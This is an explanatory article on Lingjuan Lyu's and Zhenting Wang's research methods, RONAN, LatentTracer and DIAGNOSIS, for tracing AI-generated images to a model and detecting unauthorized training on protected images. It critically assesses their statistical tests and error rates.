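# Lingjuan Lyu's research on detecting unauthorized training data and tracing AI-generated images

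## Two questions about image generators, and the tools available by early 2023

Lingjuan Lyu leads research on privacy-preserving machine learning at Sony AI. In 2023 and 2024, Lyu, Zhenting Wang of Rutgers University and several co-authors published three methods for investigating AI image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Two of the methods, RONAN and LatentTracer, test whether a given model made a given image. The third, DIAGNOSIS, tests whether somebody trained a given model on images without the owner's permission.

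Suppose an illustrator finds a model on a sharing site that produces pictures in her style, and she suspects it was trained on her paintings. Suppose also that a company suspects its own image model generated a picture in a stranger's advertisement, perhaps after someone copied the model's files. The illustrator wants to know what a model was trained on, and the company wants to know where an image came from.

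Answering one question does not answer the other. A model may have been trained on the illustrator's whole portfolio even if it did not generate a particular poster that imitates her. Proof that the company's model made the advertisement would not show which pictures the model was trained on.

The illustrator's complaint has real precedents. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Reddit user built a model that imitated the American artist Hollie Mengert and released it for anyone to use. *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three uses for RONAN, one of which is the company's case. Police could also use it to link an abusive image to a suspect's model, and competition judges could check whether artwork an entrant claims as their own came from an open-source generator.

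They call the company's problem origin attribution, which means deciding whether a given model *M* generated a given image *x*. Images that *M* generated are its belonging images, and all others, including photographs and the output of other generators, are non-belonging. *DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the illustrator's problem as deciding whether any of the data used to train *M* came from a protected set of pictures *D*. The answer is a single yes or no for the whole set and doesn't show which paintings were used.

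Both problems differ from the more familiar one of telling AI images from real ones. A detector for that task doesn't identify a model or a training set, so it gives the illustrator and the company little to act on.

### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Most disputes in this area involve latent diffusion models, the best known of which is Stable Diffusion, which is free to download. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images so that it can turn pure noise into a picture. Early versions worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, wrote that training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time on a high-end graphics chip. They reduced the computation by running the process on compressed representations of images.

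The compression comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder *E* turns an image *x* into a latent *z* = *E*(*x*), a much smaller array of numbers, and the decoder *D* turns the latent back into a close but inexact copy of the image, *D*(*z*). If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 points, with a few numbers at each point.

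A second network then learns to remove noise from latents. During training, the developers add random noise ε to the latent of a captioned image and ask the network to predict that noise. The quantity they minimize is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent, t marks how much noise it contains, τ(y) is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A low value means that the network can tell noise from picture at every stage, with the caption as a guide.

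To make a new image, a user supplies a prompt. The software draws a latent of pure noise, and the network cleans it over many steps while the prompt steers each one. The decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, which introduced LatentTracer, write the whole sequence as

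x = D(C(p, n))

where *p* is the prompt, *n* the starting noise and *C* the generation process in latent space.

In this formula, the user controls much of *C*, including the choice of sampler (the procedure that schedules the cleaning steps), and an outsider looking at the picture usually knows none of those choices. The decoder is deterministic, so the same latent always gives the same pixels. Developers can also train an autoencoder once and reuse it, as Rombach and colleagues point out, so several models may share one decoder. *PiD* (2026) lists generators, such as Parti and LlamaGen, that produce latents without diffusion but still need an autoencoder's decoder to turn them into pixels.

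### Fine-tuning, and what an investigator can see

Few people can afford to train such a model from scratch, but many can afford fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of images. One popular method takes its name from *DreamBooth* (2022). The user collects three to five images of a subject and pairs them with a prompt that contains a made-up identifier, such as "A [V] dog" in the example that *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reproduces. After training, the model can generate images of that particular dog when a prompt includes the identifier. DreamBooth adjusts all of the model's parameters, including those of the part that processes text, according to *DreamTuner* (2023). Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, costs less because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which people can share as a separate file.

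An imitator of a famous artist may not need either method. A general model that has seen many captioned works by the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski will produce a painting in his style when prompted. This doesn't work for artists with less work online, so their imitators fine-tune a model instead. Shan and colleagues found that as few as 20 pieces were enough, and that fine-tuning took 18.3 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card. They also describe CivitAI, a large online marketplace where people exchange the fine-tuned models. The illustrator's suspect is therefore quite likely to be an individual with a home computer who has published no list of training images.

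What an investigator can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model itself, including its internal values and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). Black-box access means being able only to submit prompts and see the resulting images. RONAN and LatentTracer need white-box access. That is reasonable when the investigator works for the model's owner, but a competition judge could use these methods only on open models, not on a commercial service. DIAGNOSIS needs only black-box access, which suits an illustrator who can reach a stranger's model only through a website.

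### What the existing tools could do

For the company, the obvious tool in early 2023 was a watermark, an often invisible signal embedded in an image that can be read later. *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content* (Chen, Fu and Lyu, 2023) noted that Google was already watermarking the images it released from Parti. But a watermark has to be added when the image is made or immediately afterwards. There is nothing to detect in an image without one, and someone running a stolen copy of a model has every reason not to add it.

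Even when an image carries a watermark, the mark may not prove where the image came from. Wang and colleagues object in the RONAN paper that two models can carry the same watermark, so a court could not infer from it which one made the picture. They add that a thief could copy the watermark and falsely attribute images to its owner. They did not test these arguments experimentally, but by 2024 published attacks that steal or forge watermarks were cited in the LatentTracer paper.

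A developer can build a fingerprint into a model during training, so that every image the model generates carries a pattern that a matching classifier recognizes. This removes the need to mark each image, but the fingerprint cannot be added to a model that has already been trained. In a design by Yu and colleagues, which the RONAN paper describes, the developers altered the network's filters and trained the generator alongside its fingerprint classifier. Most fingerprinting work concerned generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, and the extra components could lower image quality.

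Other researchers had tried to identify which model on a list of candidates produced an image, without relying on a built-in signal. Wang and colleagues point out in the LatentTracer paper that some of these methods assume the true source is on the list and need white-box access to every candidate. The company in the example has that access to its own model but not to its competitors' models.

The illustrator had different options. The best known was Glaze, which Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed with working artists. Before posting a painting, the artist uses the software to compute a "style cloak", a barely visible change to the pixels. The cloak shifts the generator's internal representation of the painting, produced by its feature extractor, toward another style. A model fine-tuned on enough cloaked paintings associates the artist's name with the wrong style and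 produces poor imitations.

In the developers' own 2023 tests, 93% of the artists they surveyed judged the protection successful. The figure was 87.2% when the artist could cloak only a quarter of the work already online. These results apply to the models and countermeasures that existed at the time.

Wang and colleagues raise two objections to Glaze in the DIAGNOSIS paper. The first is that protection may weaken if the imitator uses a different model from the stand-in Glaze used to compute the cloak. They base this on research on related methods, not on a test of Glaze. The second is that a cloak spoils training for everyone, including people who have permission. Some artists would give permission. One participant in the Glaze survey had no problem with training as long as artists were asked and paid. Wang and colleagues call authorized training on cloaked work "impossible", which is too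 strong, because an artist who sells a license can hand over the clean originals. The objection does hold for the published copies, which are what most people collect for training.

Glaze has a plainer limitation for the illustrator in the example. It hinders imitation and produces no evidence about who attempted it.

Membership inference is a family of techniques for finding evidence that a particular item was in a model's training data. The guess is based on the model's behavior, usually on the fact that a model handles examples it was trained on slightly better than new ones. The items need no preparation, so the techniques could in principle cover paintings that have been online for years. At the time, they worked poorly on large diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, even with white-box access.

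Artists could also search for their work in training data on Have I Been Trained, a website from the company Spawning AI. Such a search can cover only public datasets, not a hobbyist's private folder of 20 paintings.

Another approach was to mark the training images and look for the mark's effect on the model. Researchers had done this for classifiers, which sort images into categories. For image generators, Yu and colleagues had a version that used a fingerprint encoder to mark the training images, but it required marking every image in the training set. An infringer who mixed one artist's work with images from elsewhere would defeat it.

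### Lyu's part in the work

Lyu heads the Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning team at Sony AI, according to the company's undated profile, *Lingjuan Lyu*. Lyu's own page, *Dr. Lingjuan Lv/Lyu*, gives a broader title, Global Head of Computer Vision and Privacy-preserving Machine Learning at Sony. That page is also undated but mentions a NeurIPS 2025 paper.

In an interview for Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2025), Lyu traced this interest to early research on image watermarks and a first paper on intellectual property protection in 2011. The team started in 2021, worked mainly on privacy for cameras and sensors for its first two years, and expanded into image generation in 2023. Lyu also called intellectual property protection critical to business value at "creator-centric companies like Sony", so the research serves commercial as well as academic interests.

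The team usually focuses on defense. Sony AI's *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Blog Series* (2023) lists membership inference among the attacks that threaten a deployed model, because it can expose whose data the model was trained on. The illustrator, however, wants that information exposed.

Wang is the lead author of the papers on all three methods, and Lyu is the corresponding author. Chen Chen of Sony AI and Shiqing Ma, an academic computer scientist, are co-authors of each. Wang did the DIAGNOSIS work, and part of the work on RONAN and LatentTracer, while interning at Sony AI. The papers appeared at three of the field's main conferences: RONAN at NeurIPS 2023, DIAGNOSIS at ICLR 2024 and LatentTracer at ICML 2024. The RONAN paper was titled *Where Did I Come From?* at NeurIPS, and Sony AI lists it under that title.

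The survey by Chen and colleagues covers eight concerns about AI-generated content, including privacy, bias and environmental impact. They found it unclear whether generated images qualify for copyright protection, and saw no shared legal understanding across countries. They also noted that because a model can produce an unlimited number of images, nobody can find every work it was trained on by checking its output.

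On consent, they proposed telling creators in advance and paying those who agree each time someone uses the model, in proportion to how much their work contributes. Such a scheme would have to measure each creator's contribution, which takes much more than detecting whether a dataset was used.

They hoped to establish provenance largely through watermarks. Lyu's shorter, single-author version of *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content*, also from 2023, gives the example of Stable Diffusion generating pictures with the watermark of Getty Images, the photo agency. The mark had carried over unintentionally from training images into the model's output, and DIAGNOSIS depends on the same effect.

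The longer survey cites both 2023 papers with Wang and calls them "novel watermark techniques". That description loosely fits DIAGNOSIS, since the owner alters pictures before releasing them, but not RONAN, which adds nothing to the image or the model and so can be used on pictures that nobody prepared in advance.

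## 2023: tracing an image by asking the model to reproduce it

RONAN, short for "Reverse-engineering-based Origin Attribution", works because a model can usually reproduce its own images more closely than it can reproduce photographs or other generators' images. The company in the example would search for the input that makes its own model produce the closest match to the picture in the advertisement, then measure the remaining difference.

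### How the test works

The investigator starts with an image *x* and white-box access to a model *M*. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Where Did I Come From?*, define the search as

i* = argmin_i L(M(i), x)

where *i* is an input to the model, M(i) is the resulting image, and *L* measures the distance between two images. The software tries an input, compares the result with *x*, uses the model's gradients to adjust the input, and repeats. The distance left at the end is the reconstruction loss, A(M, x) = L(M(i*), x). The default for *L* is mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values.

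For most models, the method searches over the random noise that the model turns into a picture. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it searches only over the latent that the decoder receives, so it doesn't use the prompt or the denoising steps. A positive result for this model therefore means that its decoder can reproduce the image well, and another model with the same decoder could presumably also test positive.

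Some pictures are easier to reproduce than others, whichever model is used. A clear sky leaves a smaller loss than a crowded street. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide the loss by the loss on a reference model M_r:

A′(M, x) = A(M, x) / A(M_r, x)

The default reference model is a Consistency Model trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Consistency Models are related to diffusion models but generate images faster. In one example, a web photograph of a Shiba dog had a loss of 0.0078 on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 0.029 on the reference model, which gives a calibrated loss of about 0.27. A Shiba picture generated by Stable Diffusion had losses of 0.0005 and 0.022, which gives a calibrated loss of about 0.02.

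Those two pictures are similarly complex, so calibration makes little difference to the comparison. It matters more for simple images. Another outside picture in the paper had a loss of only 0.0028, but the reference model could reproduce it easily too, so its calibrated loss was 0.28, about the same as the Shiba photograph's.

The investigator still has to decide how high a loss is too high. For this, *M* generates 100 images from random inputs, and the investigator calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their calibrated losses. Grubbs' test, a statistical procedure from 1950 for finding outliers, then supplies the threshold. RONAN classes *x* as a belonging image if

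(A′(M, x) − μ) / σ < ((N − 1) / √N) · √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

Here *N* is 100 and *t* is the critical value of the t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom at a significance level of 0.05/N. The right-hand side is about 3.2, so an image passes unless its calibrated loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations above the average for the model's own images.

Wang and colleagues give the null hypothesis as "*x* is non-belonging", the reverse of the test's usual form. In a worked example from NIST, the US standards agency, the null hypothesis is that the data contain no outliers. RONAN's inequality does follow the usual form, so RONAN in effect treats the image as the model's unless the loss is high enough to rule that out. The significance level is meant to limit how often the test rejects the model's own images, but it doesn't limit how often the test accepts someone else's, which would be the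 more serious mistake in a lawsuit.

### The separability theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions a single threshold would separate belonging from non-belonging images without error. The theorem assumes that *M* is deterministic and that the search always finds the lowest possible loss. Then for every belonging image *x* and every non-belonging image *x′*,

A(M, x′) > A(M, x)

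The proof assumes a perfect search. If *x* belongs to *M*, some input produces it exactly, and the search finds that input. The distance there is zero, so A(M, x) = 0. If *x′* does not belong to *M*, no input produces it exactly, so A(M, x′) > 0.

This is close to true by definition, because the paper formally defines a belonging image as any image that *M* *can* produce. The company, however, wants to know whether its model *did* produce the one in the advertisement. The answers differ if two models can make the same picture. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with two generators that can each output any pair of numbers. One is about three times as likely as the other to produce a pair close to (1, 1), but a perfect search would find an exact match in both.

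Such overlaps are probably rare for some models. Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, point out that the face generator ProGAN turns 512 numbers into more than three million pixel values. Its possible outputs are only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and two separately trained generators are unlikely to produce the same ones. The argument is weaker for Stable Diffusion, whose latents contain well over ten thousand numbers.

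The assumption of a deterministic model also doesn't directly fit many generators, which add random noise as they work. Wang and colleagues deal with this by counting the noise as part of the input, but that gives the search more freedom to fit images the model would never normally produce. *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shows that anyone who controls the random values entering the last layer of StyleGAN, another face generator, can make it output any image. Every image would then count as belonging to the model, and the theorem could not be used to separate the model's images from others. The extra freedom did little harm in the one comparison available for the StyleGAN family. When Wang and colleagues searched a larger input space, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.0% on one model and rose from 93.0% to 93.5% on another.

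In practice, gradient descent can stop at an input that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the theorem's certainty with a probability, P(A(M, x′) > A(M, x)) ≥ λ, where λ might be 90%. The theorem doesn't determine λ, which has to be found by experiment and depends on the search method. On Stable Diffusion, running the diffusion process backward to recover the input did barely better than chance, and adding a machine-written caption as a guide raised accuracy only to 62.5%. Searching for the latent directly reached 87.5%.

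The proof also requires the model's exact output. Albright and McCloskey note that even saving an image without compression changes it slightly, because the software rounds the pixel values. An image found online will therefore almost never have a loss of exactly zero, even if the model generated it.

### Results

The preprint covers tests on eight models, and the NeurIPS version covers tests on eleven. Most tests used 100 images from the inspected model and 100 from elsewhere. Many of the models were small ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels across.

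In the NeurIPS version, RONAN recognized an average of 96.07% of the images the model had generated, and Wang and colleagues put the false positive rate at around 5%. Average accuracy in telling these images from others was 94.2% when the others were the model's own training photographs, and 95.9% when they were similar photographs the model had not seen. When the others were generated by different models, average accuracy was 96.45% for models with a different architecture trained on the same data, and 93.0% for models with the same architecture trained on different data.

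The averages hide a large difference between the two kinds of error:

| Inspected model | Outside images | Own images missed, per 100 | Outside images wrongly flagged, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a small early GAN | Its training photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 0 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Output of TransGAN | 5 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Output of StyleGAN2-ADA | 4 | 7 |
| Consistency Model | Unseen ImageNet photographs | 4 | 11 |
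| Consistency Model | Output of a Consistency Model trained on other data | 5 | 13 |
| ControlGAN, trained on birds | Output of StackGAN-v2 | 4 | 17 |
| Consistency Model | Its training photographs (ImageNet) | 4 | 24 |

Misses stayed between 3 and 5 per 100 in all the tests of this size on unedited images with the default settings, while false positives ranged from 0 to 24. The investigator sets RONAN's threshold using only the model's own images, so the miss rate is fairly stable, but the false positive rate depends on how well the model reproduces other images. For the Consistency Model, RONAN wrongly attributed to it more than twice as many of its training photographs as unseen ones, possibly because the model is especially good at reproducing pictures it was trained on.

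The miss rate is higher than expected from the formula. If the losses followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.2 standard deviations would reject only about one in a thousand of the model's own images. NIST's *GRUBBS TEST* advises checking for normality first, but Wang and colleagues report no such check. A few failed searches with very high losses could explain the extra misses.

The preprint reported a lower average, 95.3%, for models with different architectures. The average rose in the later version because Wang and colleagues added nine pairs of models trained on CIFAR-10, where the task is easier, not because RONAN improved. On the four pairs trained on ImageNet or bird photographs, average accuracy was about 92% in both versions.

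RONAN could also distinguish closely related models, at least small ones. It was 96.5% accurate on two copies of DCGAN that shared 90% of their training images. The experiments did not test whether RONAN could distinguish a model from a fine-tuned version of it, which matters if the company built its own model by fine-tuning a public one. Zhang and colleagues had tested their method on fine-tuned models in 2020, and it correctly attributed 90.9% of images among twelve face generators, nine of which were lightly fine-tuned versions of the other three.

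The preprint's only test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 used 20 photographs of Shiba dogs and 20 pictures generated from the prompt "A cute Shiba on the grass." RONAN recognized 18 of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 3 photographs, an accuracy of 87.5%. Without calibration, it flagged 7 photographs and accuracy fell to 75%. This evidence is weak because 3 errors in 20 photographs are compatible with an actual false positive rate of anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The test also included no images from other AI models, so a detector that could only tell AI images from real ones might have done as well.

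The NeurIPS version added a much better test, in which RONAN was 91.6% accurate on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion and 1,000 from DeepFloyd IF, another text-to-image model. Wang and colleagues do not break this down by model, but if RONAN missed about 5% of Stable Diffusion's images, as it did in smaller tests, it must have wrongly flagged about 12% of DeepFloyd's as Stable Diffusion's. A different group, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), report in *AEDR* that reconstruction methods often do worse on newer models.

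Someone who wants to avoid detection can edit the picture. The preprint reports 90.5% accuracy on DCGAN images altered with one Instagram-style filter. RONAN still recognized 96 of 100 belonging images but wrongly flagged 15 outside images, whereas without the filter it had flagged none of DCGAN's training photographs. This is odd, because changing only the evader's pictures should have increased misses, not false alarms. One possible explanation is that the threshold was recalculated from filtered images, which an investigator could do only by knowing which filter the evader had used.

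The NeurIPS version added a test with blurred images. Accuracy was 92.5% with the lightest blur, 83.0% with the next and 58.0% with the third, which is not far above chance. Wang and colleagues reply that strong blurring also ruins the picture, which is fair for images this small. They did not test cropping or JPEG compression, although most pictures online have been cropped, compressed or both.

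RONAN is also slow. On one workstation graphics card, it took about 54 seconds per image for StyleGAN2-ADA, 154 seconds for the Consistency Model and 605 seconds for Stable Diffusion. Setting the threshold for Stable Diffusion from 100 images would therefore take about 17 hours, though this only has to be done once for each model.

### Was RONAN the first?

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their paper is the first to focus on this problem, and they do not mention earlier attribution methods based on reconstruction. The NeurIPS version keeps the claim but adds a comparison with two of those methods.

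Albright and McCloskey, who worked at Honeywell, had used the same kind of search four years earlier. They searched each candidate generator for the closest match to an image and attributed the image to the generator with the lowest loss. To avoid getting stuck, they repeated each search from 10 or 20 random starting points. On 1,500 faces from three GANs, they correctly attributed 95% of the images from ProGAN and 100% of those from the other two. The misattributions they show came from searches that had clearly failed.

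Like other methods that work from a list of candidates, Albright and McCloskey's requires access to every model on the list, and the true source must be among them. If the picture in the advertisement were a photograph, the method would still attribute it to a generator. Albright and McCloskey recognized that an analyst could reject poor matches, but thought a cutoff would be hard to choose because even a successful reconstruction could differ visibly from the original. In one of their examples, the lips were slightly more closed in the reconstruction. RONAN's main advance is a way to set that cutoff using only the inspected model and a reference model.

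Wang and colleagues also tested the older approach on images from Stable Diffusion and StyleGAN2-ADA, with access to both models. It attributed all 200 images to Stable Diffusion, for an accuracy of 50%, compared with 94.5% for RONAN. This is probably because a search over Stable Diffusion's large latent can closely match almost any picture, including those from StyleGAN2-ADA. The lowest loss is therefore a poor guide to origin when the models differ this much.

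A closer precedent is *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced the face generator StyleGAN2. The paper tested one generator at a time, comparing how well it could reproduce its own images and real ones. For StyleGAN2, the distances between images and their reproductions barely overlapped between the two groups. The paper did not turn this into a decision rule or try it on other types of model, so RONAN is still arguably the more general method, but testing a single model by reconstruction was not new.

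Laszkiewicz and colleagues worked on the single-model problem at the same time. They reverse only the model's last layer, which is much faster, and train an anomaly detector on the results. Wang and colleagues object that this doesn't work for models whose last layer cannot be reversed, or for many modern diffusion models.

### What the authors proposed to use it for

The two versions differ on how useful an attribution would be in a copyright dispute. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues wrote that RONAN would be especially useful where the copyright in an image should belong to the model's owner and not to the person who wrote the prompt. In the NeurIPS version, they dropped this claim and warned that tracing an image to a model does not settle who owns the image, because the people who supplied the training data or wrote the prompt may also have a claim, so a court could treat the result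 as a "reference" but not as a conclusion.

The plagiarism example also changed. In the preprint, competition judges check entries against open-source models, while in the later version the owner of a commercial service such as Midjourney checks whether an entry came from its own model. The later example better fits the need for white-box access.

The police example, linking an abusive image to a suspect's model, is harder to defend. If the suspect had downloaded a public model, many other people would have the same files, so a match would identify the model but not the person. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2020 against relying on reconstruction where precision is critical. They suggested that developers keep a record of everything their models generate, so they could show when an image was not theirs.

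## 2023 to 2026: detecting training on protected images

DIAGNOSIS helps an illustrator find out whether a stranger trained a model on her paintings, which RONAN can't do. The method marks her paintings before she posts them. A model trained on marked pictures tends to reproduce the mark, so she can look for it in the model's output.

### How the test works

By default, the mark, or signal function, is a slight warp of the image. The software lays a grid over the picture, about 51 by 51 points for an image 512 pixels square, and draws a random horizontal and vertical shift for each point. It multiplies the shifts by a chosen warping strength, spreads them smoothly across the image and moves the pixels by the resulting amounts. The owner applies the same warp to every picture she coats and keeps the warp secret.

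The owner then trains a signal classifier to tell her coated pictures from the originals. Wang and colleagues used ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, which took about 18 minutes to train on one graphics card. She holds back 10% of her pictures to check how often the classifier wrongly flags an uncoated one.

To test a suspect model, the owner of the pictures has it generate 50 images from prompts like her pictures' captions, then runs the classifier on them. The share of images flagged is her estimate of the memorization strength, α, the probability that an image from the model carries the warp.

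DIAGNOSIS comes in two versions. In the unconditional version, the owner warps all her images at strength 2 and leaves the captions unchanged. A model trained on them should warp every image it generates. In the triggered version, she warps only 20% of the images, at strength 1, and adds the meaningless word "tq" to the start of their captions. The model learns to warp an image only when the prompt begins with "tq".

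The triggered version works only if the trainer keeps the owner's captions, which is plausible when the owner is a company that sells captioned datasets. Someone who copies paintings from an illustrator's portfolio site will probably write new captions or generate them with software, so the illustrator needs the unconditional version.

The owner concludes that the model was trained on her pictures if

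√(N − 1) · (α − β − τ) − t · √(α − α²) > 0

Here *N* is the number of generated images, α is the share flagged, and β is the share of uncoated held-back pictures that the classifier wrongly flags. The safety margin τ is 0.05. The critical value *t*, about 1.68 for 50 images, comes from the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom at a 5% significance level. The term √(α − α²) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability α. The rule is therefore met when the flagged share exceeds β + τ by more than chance variation among the images would explain.

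For N = 50 and β = 0, the condition becomes 7(α − 0.05) > 1.68√(α − α²), which holds when α is above 13.1%. At least seven of the 50 images must therefore be flagged. With seven, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.58, while with six they are 0.49 and 0.54.

### Results

Wang and colleagues tested nine fine-tuning settings, using two versions of Stable Diffusion and pictures of Pokémon, celebrities, birds and a dog. In each setting they trained 20 models with coated pictures and 20 without, and DIAGNOSIS classified all of them correctly. The average memorization strength was 91.2% for the models trained with coated pictures and 5.1% for the others.

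They also trained VQ Diffusion, another text-to-image model, on bird photographs without a fine-tuning shortcut. Memorization strength was 96% with the unconditional version and 100% with the triggered version, compared with 6% and 4% without coated pictures. Each figure seems to come from a single model.

In the dog experiment, the protected set contained only five photographs, too few to train a classifier, so Wang and colleagues trained it on 5,180 other dog pictures. An illustrator with a few dozen paintings might also need similar images to train one.

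An imitator may mix an artist's work with pictures from elsewhere. In a test on bird photographs, protected pictures made up 25%, 35% or 50% of the training data, and the rest showed other species. Both versions of DIAGNOSIS were 100% accurate, although the triggered version by default coats only a fifth of the protected pictures. In a test on Pokémon pictures, where a quarter of the training data was protected, both versions detected all 10 trained models, while the earlier fingerprinting method by Yu and colleagues detected none.

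Another experiment on the Pokémon pictures is less encouraging for the unconditional version:

| Share of training pictures coated | Memorization strength, unconditional | Memorization strength, triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

At a coating rate of 10%, the unconditional version flags less than the 13.1% of images required and fails to detect the model. At 20%, it flags seven images out of 50, the minimum needed to pass. These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect detection at 25% in the mixed-data tests. In the bird test, at least, the coated pictures showed different species from the rest, so the model may have associated the warp with those species and reproduced it when prompts named them. An artist's name in the captions might have the same effect, but the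 unconditional version can't be relied on when the artist's work is a small part of a large collection.

The coating modestly reduces image quality. Wang and colleagues measured this with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. FID rose from 199 for an ordinary model to 218 for one with unconditional memorization. Part of this difference may be noise, because they used only 50 prompts and FID for the unconditional version changed by as much as 12.8 points between neighboring coating rates without rising steadily. A stronger warp is easier to detect but reduces quality further. At strength 3, the classifier flagged every image and FID rose to 250.

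Detection also stayed at 100% when the trainer heavily compressed, blurred, sharpened or otherwise distorted the pictures during training, although the resulting models were worse.

### How often it might accuse an innocent model

A method that makes no errors on 20 innocent models could still have a false positive rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 13.9%.

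Pooling all nine settings gives 180 innocent models and lowers that limit to 1.65%. But Wang and colleagues made the models within each setting by changing the random seed, so the 180 models are much more alike than those on a sharing site.

Suppose the illustrator checks 1,000 models, of which 10 were trained on her work. At a false positive rate of 1.65%, she would wrongly flag about 16 of the other 990, more than the number that were trained on her work. The true rate may be far lower, but the experiments don't establish that. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a detector's score can justify a closer look and still be far too weak for a public accusation.

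The 5% significance level in the decision rule doesn't solve this problem. It allows for chance variation among the 50 images but assumes that β describes how the classifier behaves on an innocent model's output. The owner measures β on her own uncoated pictures, where it was 0% at the default strength, but the classifier flagged 5.1% of innocent models' images on average. The margin τ covers only about that average. If the classifier wrongly flags 5.1% of a model's images, the model will reach seven out of 50 in about 1.3% of tests. If the rate is 10%, as it conceivably could be for a model that favors wavy outlines, this will happen in about 23% of tests.

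Some evidence suggests that classifiers of this type do badly on unfamiliar pictures. In *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a two-way classifier to recognize their own coating and tried it on everyday photographs from a public collection. Their test wrongly reported a match every time, even though its nominal error rate was one in a billion. This result doesn't measure DIAGNOSIS's error rate, because the coating was not a warp, but DIAGNOSIS also uses a two-way classifier that learns what uncoated pictures look like from a narrow set.

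The DIAGNOSIS paper words its null hypothesis confusingly, as "unauthorized usage is not detected", which describes the test's outcome rather than a fact about the model. *EnTruth* (2024), a later dataset watermark with a similar test, better states the null hypothesis as the model not having been fine-tuned on the protected dataset. Neither test can establish whether the trainer had permission, so the owner has to show that by other means.

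### What would count as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, ask what a data owner would have to show a judge. Their answer is that the model's behavior would be very unlikely if it had not been trained on the data. For a model *f*, a disputed item *x*, a test statistic *T* and a set *S* of incriminating results, the false positive rate is

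FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S | f was trained without x ]

where the probability is over the randomness of training. Measuring it directly means training the model again, many times, without *x*. Outsiders can't do this for a large commercial model because they don't know the rest of the training set and couldn't afford the computation.

Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing *x* with items the model cannot have been trained on, such as articles published after its training data was collected. Zhang and colleagues object that newer articles differ in subject and style, so a model may respond to them differently even if it was not trained on *x*.

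Unpublished drafts, which seem a better comparison, are still flawed because publishing a work leads other people to write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model never trained on the books would still score the Potter version as more familiar, because it would have learned from reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them.

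The argument is strongest for large commercial models. It is weaker for fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, because an investigator could realistically fine-tune hundreds of versions without the protected images, though they would have to guess which other pictures and settings the suspect had used.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is extraction, where the model reproduces a long or distinctive part of the item. The other two are random canaries and watermarked data, which both depend on a random choice the owner makes before publication.

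A canary is a meaningless item planted in the data, such as a random string hidden in a web page. The owner draws it at random from a set 𝒳 of equally likely alternatives, and later ranks the whole set by how strongly the model responds to each item. If the canary never influenced the model, it is no more likely than any other item to rank near the top, so its chance of landing in the top *k* is at most k/|𝒳|. This bound holds for any model and requires no retraining. Watermarked text works similarly, with a secret random key in place of the canary.

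DIAGNOSIS meets only part of this standard. The owner draws the warp at random before release, but the decision rule doesn't use that randomness. It compares the suspect's images with a fixed allowance for error rather than with the results other warps would have given.

The illustrator could use extra warps to limit the false positive rate. She would draw 100 warps, choose one at random to coat her pictures, and leave the other 99 unused. She would then train a classifier for each warp in the same way and run all 100 on the same images from the suspect model. If she counted a detection only when the warp she used had the highest score, with no ties, the false positive rate would be at most 1%. At 18 minutes per classifier, this would take about 30 hours of computing. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 1,000 warps and nearly two weeks.

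She would also have to prove she had not picked the warp after seeing the model, for instance by depositing the full list and her choice with a third party before release. The bound would fail if an innocent developer had trained on images generated by someone else's infringing model, since those images could have passed on the warp.

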